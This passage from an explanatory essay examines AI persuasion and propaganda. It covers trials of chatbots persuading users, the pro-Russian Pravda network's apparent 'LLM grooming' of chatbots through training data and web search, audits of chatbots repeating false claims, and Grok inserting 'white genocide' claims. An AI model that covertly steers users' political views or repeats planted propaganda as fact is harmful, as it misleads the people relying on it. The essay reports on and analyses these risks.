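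The trial may even overstate how much stealth persuasion could do in an election. The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they paid users to have at least ten conversations a week. But they also told the chatbot to be restrained, and a company that controls a popular chatbot could push harder. The company would risk losing customers, though, since even the restrained version made users less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it.

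When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the debating experiments five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The AI had also raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote, or keep talking to them.

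These experiments count against the first view, because people who know they are talking to a machine meant to persuade them can still change their minds. But they give more support to the third view, because better arguments make each conversation more effective but don't solve the problem of getting an audience, which already limited mass persuasion before AI.

### Articles written for machines

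A campaign that can't draw people into conversation may still reach them through chatbots they already use. The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. That is nearly 10,000 a day. The sites collect material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own.

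In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The group called this tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots. The motive is a guess based on the network's output, and operators might also produce so many articles to impress whoever pays them.

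Such articles could influence a chatbot through its training data. Developers collect text from the web, filter it, remove duplicates and train a model to predict what comes next, so a claim that appears in many documents is more likely to appear in the model's answers. If an average article has 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the network publishes 1.8 billion tokens a year, about 0.01% of the 15 trillion in FineWeb, an open collection of English web text for training models. But if nobody else has written about a particular claim, the network could supply everything a model learns about it. Removing duplicates should work well against copied articles, though a campaign could use AI to reword each copy.

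Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb for state media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government mouthpieces. These outlets supplied only 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025, but the government-controlled share of those pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last and steepest part of the rise happened mostly because independent outlets blocked web crawlers. State media make up much more of the available text in some smaller languages (7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur), and more than half of that comes from government-controlled outlets.

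Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Waight and colleagues in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. The experiment doesn't show that the Pravda network has had a similar effect. Developers can also remove propaganda before training, as they did with Russian state propaganda for the model described in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026).

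Articles can also reach a chatbot through web search, without the chatbot being trained on them. The chatbot finds pages that match a question, reads a few and bases its answer on them. Suppose it picks five matching pages at random, and 150 of the matching pages belong to the network. If 1,000 reliable pages also match, it will read fewer than one of the network's pages on average. If only two reliable pages match, nearly all five will come from the network. Search engines reduce the danger by ranking pages partly by quality, but they can't promote reliable pages that don't exist. Researchers call a topic with few good sources a data void.

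A campaign can also place its claims in sources that chatbots rate highly. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation, reports that even Wikipedia has cited sites in the Pravda network.

### How often chatbots repeat propaganda

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims about a third of the time. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues at Manchester and Bern got a much lower figure. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each in two countries to collect 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited one of the network's sites, mostly while questioning the claim.

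Almost all the citations came in answers to very specific questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the results better than grooming does. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim in order to warn about it.

The criticism of NewsGuard's counting is important, but the contrast between data voids and grooming is less convincing. Every invented story starts in a data void, because no reliable outlet has reported an event that never happened. A network that publishes the story on 150 sites is exploiting that void, whether or not its operators meant to influence chatbots. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a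 flock of sheep. A Russian operation had invented the claim, and six of the chatbots repeated it as fact.

The citations are also weak evidence about training. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim in Alyukov and colleagues' test, only four used the network's sites to do so. The rest may have come from other websites or from the models' training, which outsiders can't easily trace. The test was small, with just three questions about widely debunked claims.

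The newest detailed figures come from July 2026. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had recently spread. They asked each chatbot one neutral and one leading question about each story. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The remaining answers included muddled ones, such as a Meta AI response that presented a false story as a real magazine report and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

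NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search, which few audits do. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than search engines did. A search engine was counted as failing if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false story. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and Bing's usually failed to debunk the stories. People who replace ordinary searches with a chatbot may therefore be slightly safer from this kind of propaganda, while those who read only the AI summary may be worse off.

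NewsGuard's regular audits show no clear trend. The *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the failure rate, which includes refusals to answer, fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. NewsGuard (2025) reported that chatbots spread falsehoods 35% of the time in August, and the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put that figure at more than 28% in January 2026. The January audit used only ten false claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeated would have added ten percentage points.

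In all these audits, the auditors ask about claims they already know to be false. Google told NPR that such questions are rare, so ordinary users should get false answers much less often. But the English-language results may understate the problem in other countries. In *AI Misinformation Monitor* (2025), Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues tested chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting refusals as failures.

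On well-covered subjects, the third view again fits best, because millions of extra articles seem to barely change chatbots' answers. The second view has a stronger case on obscure claims and in languages with little independent news, where a campaign can supply most of what a chatbot finds. Someone who asks only the chatbot never sees the doubtful websites behind its answer.

### Which sources chatbots choose

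A chatbot that answers from a handful of pages selects sources for its users, somewhat as an editor would. If it favors known outlets, it could send attention back to them, even from people who never check a source. There are some signs of this. In an informal test published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), chatbots drew on *The Kyiv Independent* and *Kyiv Post* and never on Pravda sites. In NPR's test, ChatGPT warned that figures for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts.

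The preference isn't reliable, though. NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. Claude cited such sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded, which suggests that bad sources may have led to the failures.

A fact-check that few people read may still correct the answers that many people get from chatbots. The same potential reach tempts propagandists. Morgan Wack, who studied the DC Weekly propaganda site, told NPR that models may answer questions about false claims much better when their training data includes fact-checks. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, described a chatbot that found the only existing rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, and summarised it for him. However, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave it misinformation about false claims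 even after it had published fact-checks of those claims.

Established outlets can also lose this advantage by blocking the software that gathers text for AI companies. They have a commercial reason to do so, since people who get the news from a chatbot may not visit the outlet itself. Propagandists want machines to copy their work, so they have no reason to block the software or charge for access. Unless AI companies pay for access, the text they can use may become less reliable as more good publishers block them.

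Whoever controls a chatbot can also change which claims it favours. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed because the claims were out of place. A single user would find it much harder to notice a change in which newspapers a chatbot cites, though researchers could detect it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers.

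A strong preference for famous outlets would protect chatbots from networks like Pravda, but it would also hide honest new outlets. A two-person news site in a small Moldovan town may be the only reliable source on events there, but it has few links and no international reputation, so to a chatbot it may look much like one of the network's 150 sites.
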